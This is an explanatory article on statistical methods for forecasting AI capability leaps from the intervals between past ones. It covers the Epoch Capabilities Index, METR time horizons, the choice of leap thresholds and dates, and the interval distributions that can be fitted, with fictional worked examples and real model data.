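# Forecasting an AI system's next capability leap from the intervals between past ones: the statistics and their limits

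## Leaps, intervals and rates

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to extrapolate from the intervals between past leaps in capability. A forecaster lists the dates on which an AI system, or one developer's line of models, became much more capable, then measures the intervals between consecutive dates. The forecaster uses those intervals to estimate when the next leap will come, or whether progress in general is speeding up. Engineers use the same methods to study machine failures, and seismologists use them to study earthquakes on a single fault.

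A *leap* here means a rise in measured capability that meets a stated rule, such as "any new record on a given test" or "a gain of at least five points". Different rules produce different lists of leaps. An *interval* is the time from one leap to the next. The time since the latest leap is an *open interval*, because nobody has yet observed the next leap.

The forecaster fits a probability distribution to the intervals. This is a curve that shows how likely each length of interval is. If half of the fitted probability lies below five months, the forecast is even odds of a new leap within five months of the last one. The forecaster can also use the curve to calculate the *hazard*, which is the chance of a leap in the next short period given that none has happened since the last leap. Forecasters use several families of curve, which imply quite different hazards.

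### An example record

The record below is fictional, and small enough to check by hand.

| Leap | Month | Interval since the previous leap (months) | Change from the interval before (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 17 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | 22 | 5 | −2 |
| 5 | 24 | 2 | −3 |

The four intervals add up to 24 months, so their mean is 6 months. A forecaster might want to learn from them when the next leap will come, whether leaps are coming faster, and if so, by what factor. Each question calls for a different use of the data.

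The simplest forecast adds the mean interval to the date of the last leap, which puts the next one at month 30. This doesn't account for the pattern in the table, where every interval is shorter than the one before. A straight line fitted to the four intervals follows that pattern but gives an impossible forecast. It falls by 2.6 months per interval and reaches minus half a month for the fifth, which would put the next leap about two weeks before the last one.

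The five leaps in the table give four intervals, and only three changes between neighbouring intervals. Any argument that leaps are speeding up rests on those three changes, which are not three separate pieces of evidence. The 7-month interval, for example, enters both the change from 10 to 7 and the change from 7 to 5. When the changes are averaged, the middle intervals cancel, since (−3 − 2 − 3)/3 = (2 − 10)/3, so the result depends only on the first and last intervals.

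### Rates and speed-up factors

A *rate* is the number of leaps per unit of time. Four leaps followed the first one within 24 months, so the mean interval was six months and the rate was two leaps a year. Over a whole record, the rate is the reciprocal of the mean interval.

A *speed-up factor* is a recent rate divided by an earlier one. To compute it, the forecaster has to choose a *breakpoint*, the date that separates the earlier period from the recent one. With the breakpoint at month 17, the example record has two leaps in the first 17 months and two in the next 7, so the factor is 17/7, or about 2.4. Comparing only the first interval with the last is also a correct calculation, and it gives 10/2, or 5, from the same five dates.

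If capability has a numerical scale, a forecaster can measure points gained per year instead of counting leaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among other models it rose by 6 points a year. The first rate is about 2.3 times the second, but this is not a clean comparison of progress before and after the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, because the two series overlap by some months.

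METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

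Leaps per year can also increase when points per year do not. If a developer ships two small upgrades instead of one large one, the number of new records may double while the index climbs no faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) draws a line between successive record-setting models and takes a value from it for every day, so that frequent releases are not mistaken for fast progress.

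### The mean interval and the next interval

The length of the next interval is always more uncertain than the average length, but people who quote a forecast often give the uncertainty in the average.

The following calculation assumes that all the intervals in the example record come from one unchanging distribution. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is about 3.4 months. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so with four intervals it is half of 3.4, or 1.7 months. A forecast of the next interval is less certain than the mean, because individual intervals also vary around the mean by 3.4 months. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or about 3.8 months.

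More data would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not reduce the scatter of individual intervals. With a hundred intervals and the same scatter, the standard error of the mean would be about a third of a month, but the next interval would still have a standard deviation of 3.4 months around the mean.

Statisticians express the two kinds of doubt as ranges. A *confidence interval* is a range for an unknown quantity, such as the mean, built by a method that produces ranges containing the true value a stated share of the time, often 95%. A *prediction interval* is a range for the next single observation. Neither of these is an interval in the sense of a time between leaps. Forecasting when the next leap will come requires a prediction interval.

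### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Dating a leap requires a scale for measuring capability, and single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, make poor scales over long periods. Once a model scores 98%, its successor has almost no room to show improvement, and older models would have scored zero on a test hard enough for the successor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of capability. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

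The technique comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast the expected score changes with capability around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

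A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B have both taken one benchmark, and B and C have both taken another, then B links A to C even if A and C never took the same one. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the upward trend that appears when one plots the scores against time isn't built into the method.

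The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As Epoch AI points out, a slope in points per year therefore has no meaning alone, but a change in slope does. The choice of scale doesn't affect speed-up factors, because the arbitrary unit cancels in the division.

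Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and reports the middle 90% of that range. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models, so the measured size of a past leap may change.

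The boldest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say it cannot, and they found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. The number still predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

### The time horizon

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work.

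They first paid skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for each model they fitted a curve to that decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

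Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

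A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. The model is usually several times faster than the human. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

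Because horizons grow by multiplication, forecasters plot their logarithm and state the rate as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR (2026) put the growth over the following nine months at about sixfold, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A doubling time is a kind of interval, so speed-up factors apply to it too, and the fall from seven months to three and a half is a speed-up by a factor of 2.

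Errors in task times affect estimated doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles, but the slope of log horizon over time, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. Errors that mainly affect recent models are a bigger problem for forecasting because they change that slope. METR (2026) corrected one such error in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

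The scale also has an upper limit. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite lacked long enough tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

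When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This does not show that equal steps on either scale are equal gains in ability, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI has this property. Using METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* how hard tasks are for AI models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. A forecaster who counted every tenfold rise as a leap would record a short interval before the easy one and a long interval before the hard one, even if the pace of improvement was constant.

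## Deciding what counts as a leap

Before doing any statistics, a forecaster has to decide which rises in capability count as leaps, because that decision determines the intervals. This means choosing a scale for measuring capability, a minimum size for a leap, a date for each leap, and whether to follow one developer's models or the whole field.

Suppose that each of the five leaps in the example record was a gain of at least eight points on some index. The system also gained six points in month 6 and six more in month 14, but the forecaster ignored both rises as too small. If the threshold is set at five points, both rises count as leaps, so the 10-month interval splits into intervals of 6 and 4 months, and the 7-month interval splits into 4 and 3.

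| Smallest rise that counts | Intervals (months) | Mean interval | Next leap, if it takes the mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10, 7, 5, 2 | 6 months | month 30 |
| 5 points | 6, 4, 4, 3, 5, 2 | 4 months | month 28 |

The steady shortening disappears, even though the system is the same in both rows. The 5-month interval is now longer than three of the four before it. A straight line through the six intervals still slopes downwards, but by about half a month per interval instead of 2.6. The standard deviation falls from 3.4 months to 1.4, so the forecaster would quote a narrower range for the next leap. Any speed-up factor changes too.

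### Thresholds and model lines

Real scores are just as sensitive. In Epoch AI's published table, 17 models raised the ECI record between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. Here are three reasonable rules for picking leaps out of those 17.

| Rule | Leaps | Intervals between them (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One release raises the record by at least 5 points | 2 | 3.2 |
| One release raises the record by at least 2 points | 8 | 3.2, 3.9, 3.7, 3.4, 0.8, 2.8, 1.6 |
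| The record stands at least 5 points above its level at the last leap | 5 | 3.2, 7.7, 4.1, 4.4 |

If a single release must add five points, only two OpenAI reasoning models qualify, o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). The forecaster sees no leap for the next 18 months, although the record climbed by almost 20 points in that time. If two points are enough, leaps seem to be coming faster, because the last three intervals are all shorter than the first four. If the forecaster counts a leap each time small gains add up to five points, no clear trend appears.

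The apparent speed-up under the two-point rule depends heavily on GPT-5.2 Pro, which just qualifies because it raised the record by 2.01 points. If the threshold were 2.1, the intervals of 0.8 and 2.8 months would merge into one of 3.5, and only the final interval would look short. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by 1.96 points and just misses the threshold. The 90% range around each of these two scores is more than four points wide, so we can't tell which model made the larger advance.

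The number of leaps also depends on whether we count one developer's models or the whole field's. With a threshold of four points, the field still has only two leaps, but OpenAI's own models have four. OpenAI's o3 beat the company's previous best by 4.4 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro did so by 4.8. Neither raised the field's record by nearly as much, because Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks before o3 and Gemini 3 Pro three weeks before GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone forecasting when OpenAI will next improve its models needs the list of four, while someone forecasting what the best available AI will be able to do needs the field's list.

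### Which date to use

A model can be dated in several ways, and the dates can be many months apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released the model seven months later. The preceding GPT-3.5 series finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot based on one of those models, that November (OpenAI, 2022). The interval between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore roughly half a year when measured from the end of training, but less than four months when measured from public release.

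If $T_i$ is the date on which model $i$ finished training and $d_i$ is the delay before its release, the interval between two releases is

$$(T_{i+1} + d_{i+1}) - (T_i + d_i) = (T_{i+1} - T_i) + (d_{i+1} - d_i).$$

Developers wait different lengths of time before releasing a system, which distorts the intervals between release dates. A constant delay would cancel out. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. The interval that ends with Astra's release therefore includes some extra waiting. Release dates will make progress look slower than it is if safety testing keeps getting longer, and faster if competition cuts the testing short.

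For a forecaster who studies how far AI speeds up AI research, the most relevant date is when a developer's own staff began using the model, but outsiders seldom learn it. Even the release date can be ambiguous. Astra went to a limited set of organisations first, on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 for everyone on 7 October. OpenAI released o1 and demonstrated o3 in December 2024, but did not release o3 until April 2025. The interval between the two models is four months if measured by release, but only days or weeks if o3 is dated by its demonstration.

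### Comparing the sizes of two jumps

A size threshold makes sense only if one can compare the sizes of jumps at different levels of capability. That requires an *interval scale*, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. (The name does not refer to the time between leaps.) Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 80 to 90. Places in a race lack this property, since the winner may finish a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up.

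Sceptics think that measures of AI capability are more like finishing places in a race. The scores are fairly good evidence that one model is better than another. But stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others can leave the order of the models unchanged, so the order alone cannot show which version of the scale has equal units. If Lewis is right that no available measure has equal units, then "a gain of at least five points" does not mean the same minimum gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

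The choice of scale can make leaps seem to come faster even when the growth rate is constant. Suppose a model line's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months. A forecaster who counts each doubling as a leap finds equal intervals of six months, while someone who counts each extra hour finds intervals of 13.9, 5.1, 3.2 and 2.3 months and would report a dramatic speed-up.

The same ambiguity affects real models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Measured in doublings, the step to GPT-4 was slightly larger, at 5.2 compared with 4.6 for the step to GPT-5. Measured in minutes, the step to GPT-5 was about 25 times as large as the step to GPT-4, because GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which by those ratios implies about five and a half minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3.

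Defenders of aggregate indices reply that some scales do more than rank systems. According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The argument is that a single set of capabilities has to fit all the benchmarks at once. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

However, the linearity comes partly from an assumption. Ho and colleagues looked for the simplest workable model, and assumed that a benchmark score rises roughly in line with capability except when the benchmark is much too easy or too hard. Replacing the S-shaped curve in their formula with a different shape would change the spacing between models. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together, which is mildly reassuring, but METR also fits an S-shaped curve, so both measures could be distorted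 in the same way.

On balance, a forecaster can use these scales to count leaps consistently, but not to show that the leaps are equal gains in ability. To guard against this problem, the forecaster can recount the leaps on a second scale and check whether the pattern is the same. Counting every new record as a leap avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the models, but the count then depends on how often developers release models.

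AI Impacts, a research group that studied sudden advances in the history of technology, avoided arbitrary units in another way. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses each jump in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier rate per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new invention has since taken it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". The ECI record had been rising by about three points a year before o1-mini added 6.6 points, which put o1-mini about two years ahead of the trend. That was the largest increase in the ECI record from any release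 up to June 2026, but it is far below the researchers' ten-year threshold.

Applying the formula still requires a judgement about the earlier trend. AI Impacts normally assumed a straight line or an exponential curve. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that 63 events in 37 trends beat the expected progress by at least ten years, but she judged only 15 to be clear departures from an established trend. In the other 48 cases, the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to establish the trend.

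Ship sizes show how much the assumed curve matters. The Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Measured against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and all the jumps among the navy's own ships, eight on one measure of size and eleven on another, disappeared.

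### Scoring that creates or hides leaps

A test can show a sudden jump even when the underlying ability has improved smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the pass rate goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100%. A forecaster who counts any gain of at least 20 percentage points as a leap would find two. If the examiner instead gave a mark for each correct step, the average score would rise by 10 points each time, and the forecaster would find no leaps.

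*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from multiple-choice questions or from tests that accept only an exact match. When researchers scored the same tasks with partial credit, progress was smoother and more predictable. Gaps in the data can also make a smooth curve look like a step, for example when only five models cover a range in which computing power grows many thousandfold.

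Partial credit isn't always the better measure, though. A customer who needs a working program can't use one that is nine-tenths correct. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has happened. A forecaster can reasonably count leaps in completed tasks, as long as nobody mistakes them for leaps in the underlying skill.

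Even with all-or-nothing scoring, the most extreme jumps are rare. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a new model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and its developers had increased the computing power for training more than tenfold. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish jumps relative to inputs, such as computing power and research effort, from jumps relative to time. A model trained with ten times the computing power may fall exactly on the trend of capability against computing power and still be a leap when capability is plotted against time.

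Broad indices show fewer leaps than single tests because sudden gains on different tasks rarely coincide. A forecaster will usually find more leaps in one coding benchmark than in an average of forty benchmarks over the same years.

Leaps don't show up on saturated benchmarks. Epoch AI could not compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly on most tests, because those on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were nearly saturated before GPT-5 was released. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had already scored 99% on the coding test HumanEval. Epoch AI instead compared each new model with its predecessor on tests that were prominent at the time, particularly ones on which the earlier model had scored poorly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both showed large gains, partly because the chosen tests left plenty of room for improvement.

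### What a distribution of jumps requires

Forecasters sometimes want to fit a distribution to the sizes of leaps as well as to the intervals between them. The blogger Runchey asks in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* whether progress in AI resembles a sandpile to which someone keeps adding grains. Most grains cause little movement, but a few set off avalanches. The avalanches have no typical size, and they follow a *power law*, meaning that their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size. The physicist Per Bak argued that many natural systems, including earthquakes and forest fires, behave this way.

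Extrapolating a trend is sensible if jumps cluster around a typical size. But if jump sizes follow a power law, rare, very large jumps dominate the long-run path, and nobody can predict when each will come.

Runchey sets four requirements for a test. There must be at least a few hundred events, because smaller samples cannot separate a power law from similar curves. The largest event must be at least a hundred times the size of the smallest. The events must have comparable causes, and the measure of size must mean the same thing throughout.

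Researchers have logged thousands of new benchmark records, easily enough to meet the requirement for numbers, and the records probably vary enough in size. But the size of a record depends on the age of the benchmark. Early records on a new test can be large, while scores on a test where models already reach 95% can rise by only five more points. Runchey concludes that the causes of the records are not comparable and that the measure of their size is not stable.

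One possible correction is to convert each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$, which stretches the top of the scale. A rise from 95% to 98% then counts the same as a rise from 30% to about 52%. This treats gains near the ceiling more fairly, but it depends on an assumption about how hard the last few points are to gain.

Runchey also considers the largest gain in capability during each doubling of the computing power used for training. Computing power is a more natural driver of progress than time, and it covers an enormous range. But there have been only 25 to 30 doublings since about 2010, and in that time researchers switched from one kind of neural network to another. Restricting the data to transformers, the design behind today's language models, makes the causes of the gains more comparable but leaves perhaps 15 to 30 major training runs.

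Most people who talk about leaps mean something else, such as the arrival of ChatGPT or of agents that complete long tasks alone. Runchey counts perhaps a dozen such events, which is too few for these statistics. The events clearly differ in importance, but there is no agreed unit for how much the world changed after each one, so the dataset also lacks the required measure of size. The requirement for comparable causes is hard even to state, because it isn't clear what would count as one.

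Runchey requires hundreds of events to identify a power law, but estimating a mean interval takes far fewer. A forecaster with only five leaps still needs comparable causes and a stable measure just as much.

### The GPT line

Even with OpenAI's numbered GPT models, a forecaster has to choose which models count as leaps. The forecaster could count only the whole-numbered versions, or could add GPT-3.5 and the reasoning models o1-preview and o3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), though it withheld the full model at first. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. GPT-3.5 reached the public as ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

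| Model | First public date | Interval, whole numbers only (months) | Interval, longer list (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | November 2022 | not counted | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 34 | 4 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | not counted | 18 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | not counted | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 | 4 |
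| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 | 13 |

If only whole-numbered versions count, the mean interval is about 23 months, and adding it to Astra's release puts the next leap in the summer of 2028. With the longer list, the mean is 13 months and the next leap comes in about October 2027. The last three intervals between whole-numbered versions shrink from 34 to 29 to 13 months, whereas the intervals in the longer list rise and fall, and the last is three times as long as the one before it.

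GPT-5 is the hardest entry to classify. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, judged that its improvement over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote that it was not a step change over OpenAI's other recent models. Yet Epoch AI reports a 25-fold rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These judgements are compatible because they use different starting points. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which was two months old. If o1 and o3 are on the list, they already account for most of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4, so a forecaster who also lists GPT-5 is counting some small steps alongside large ones.

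Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a capability gain. OpenAI's best score rose by almost 12 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, though the whole number stayed at 5. That is more than the seven points between o1-preview and GPT-4o, the company's main model before it.

The line also fails Runchey's requirement for comparable causes. ChatGPT came from training an existing model to hold conversations, and o1 from training a model to reason. GPT-5 was a system of more than one model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined its largest training run so far with a new technique in which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. The intervals between such different achievements are weak evidence about how long the next one will take.

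If we judge leaps by size instead of by name, a whole year can pass without one. Ryan Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that progress that year "didn't involve any very large jumps". He had thought much faster progress plausible because developers had greatly increased the size of their models and the amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Epoch AI's scores for the full year fit his judgement. Seven models raised the record, by 12 points in total, and each added fewer than three.

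However, Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. A forecaster who counted only very large jumps would have recorded none that year, even though measured progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate. Greenblatt also thought the data might reflect a single bump when o3 came out. The bump fell in 2025 because he dated models by public release, but it would fall in 2024 if o3 were dated by OpenAI's demonstration.

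### Leaps chosen in hindsight

Many forecasters list leaps without a written rule, picking the advances that stand out in hindsight. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, names GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and o3 as the models that shocked people and describes most of the rest as incremental. This fairly describes how progress felt, but shock depends on expectations as well as capability. Wildeford notes that o3 was shocking in December 2024 because its results far exceeded expectations, and that its eventual release was underwhelming by comparison. As people get used to rapid progress, the same gain surprises them less, so a list based on surprise could show leaps becoming rarer even if capability was growing steadily.

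Memory can bias a list in the opposite direction. People remember last year's middling advances but forget those of five years ago, so the list includes smaller leaps only in its recent part, which makes the intervals there shorter. Progress then seems to accelerate even if leaps of each size have occurred at a constant rate.

Looking for striking cases adds a further bias. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden technological change, many of them from the public, and warned that its sample was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The skew did little harm because the aim was to learn how such jumps happen, but it would badly bias an estimate of how often they happen.

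A forecaster can reduce these biases by writing the rule down before looking at the dates and applying it as thoroughly to the early years as to the recent ones. In the example record, both rises that the forecaster ignored came in the first 17 months. Someone compiling the list from memory in month 24 could easily have forgotten the same two and found intervals of 10, 7, 5 and 2 months.

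## Distributions that can be fitted to the intervals

After listing the past leaps, a forecaster chooses a distribution for the intervals between them. The exponential, gamma, Weibull, lognormal and power-law families cover most of the plausible choices. Each follows from a different account of how leaps happen. All five can seem to fit a short record, but the choice among them strongly affects what a long wait without a leap implies about when the next will come.

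A distribution's *density* $f(t)$ shows how likely an interval of length $t$ is relative to other lengths. Its *survival function* $S(t)$ is the chance that an interval lasts longer than $t$. The hazard per month, after $t$ months without a leap, is the ratio of the two:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}$$

### Exponential intervals

Suppose that many teams try out ideas, and that each idea has the same tiny chance of producing a leap regardless of what came before. The leaps then form a *Poisson process*, the standard model of events that happen at random at a steady average rate, such as radioactive decays. The intervals in a Poisson process have an exponential distribution:

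$$f(t) = \lambda e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad h(t) = \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of leaps. Nothing builds up between leaps, so the hazard is constant. After eight months without a leap, one is exactly as likely in the next month as it was in the first.

The usual way to estimate $\lambda$ is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the value that makes the observed intervals most probable. For the example record, the forecaster first multiplies the densities of the four intervals:

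$$L(\lambda) = \lambda e^{-10\lambda}\cdot\lambda e^{-7\lambda}\cdot\lambda e^{-5\lambda}\cdot\lambda e^{-2\lambda} = \lambda^4 e^{-24\lambda}$$

The logarithm of this product is easier to differentiate and peaks at the same $\lambda$. It equals $4\ln\lambda - 24\lambda$, and its slope is $4/\lambda - 24$. The slope is zero at the peak, so $\lambda = 4/24$, or one leap every six months. In general, the estimated rate is the number of intervals divided by their total length.

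Fitting an exponential distribution uses only the mean of the intervals. Four intervals of exactly six months would give the same curve as intervals of 10, 7, 5 and 2 months, because the distribution has no separate parameter for how regular the leaps are. On this curve, half of all intervals are shorter than 4.2 months, which is less than the mean because a few long intervals pull the mean up.

### Gamma and Weibull intervals

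A leap may instead need several steps in sequence, such as building a data centre, training a model and testing it. If there are $k$ steps, and each takes an exponentially distributed time with mean $\theta$, the total has a gamma distribution:

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma(k)$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, so $k$ need not be whole. When $k$ is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, because all the steps are still to come. It then rises towards a limit of $1/\theta$, the rate at which the last step finishes. Fitting the example record by maximum likelihood gives a $k$ of about 3.4 and a $\theta$ of about 1.8 months.

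The forecaster's definition of a leap affects what counts as one step. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI progress as a series of ideas with exponential waits between them. They point out that grouping several stages into a single "idea" generally produces waits that are not exponential. Similarly, a high threshold for leaps, which groups many small advances into each one, tends to produce more regular intervals than a low threshold.

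*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a related idea to model the arrival of AI that transforms the economy. In the model, inventing this AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs, which differ in difficulty, and each month brings a trial that may produce one.

The Weibull distribution suits a race between parallel attempts. Engineers use it for objects that fail when their weakest part fails, and *Finite-Size Effects on Return Interval Distributions for Weakest-Link-Scaling Systems* (2013) applies the same reasoning to earthquakes. For AI, the equivalent is a developer that pursues many approaches at once and achieves a leap when the first of them works. With shape $m$ and scale $s$, the formulas are

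$$f(t) = \frac{m}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{m-1}e^{-(t/s)^m}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{m}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{m-1}$$

A Weibull distribution with a shape of 1 is the exponential distribution. If the shape is below 1, the hazard falls as time passes since the last leap, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises without limit. The fitted shape for the example record is 2.2, which would mean that the longer it has been since the last leap, the more likely one is to happen soon.

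### Lognormal intervals

Sometimes delays multiply. A training run might take 30% longer because the model is larger, and a shortage of chips might then stretch the longer schedule by another 20%. When many independent factors of this kind multiply together, the logarithm of the total time is a sum of many small terms. Such sums tend towards a bell curve, which gives the time itself a lognormal distribution:

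$$f(t) = \frac{1}{t\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The fit requires only the natural logarithms of the intervals, which are 2.30, 1.95, 1.61 and 0.69. Their mean is 1.64, which converts to a geometric mean of 5.1 months. The fitted curve puts half of all intervals below that length. The standard deviation of the logs is 0.69, which corresponds to a factor of two, so the curve puts about two-thirds of intervals between 2.6 and 10.3 months.

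The hazard rises at first and then declines towards zero. In the example, it peaks about six and a half months after a leap. The later decline makes sense if projects vary widely in length, because a long wait is then a sign that the current project is one of the slow ones.

### Power-law intervals

In a power-law distribution, the hazard falls from the start:

$$f(t) = \frac{\alpha}{t_0}\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)} \text{ for } t \ge t_0, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\alpha}{t}$$

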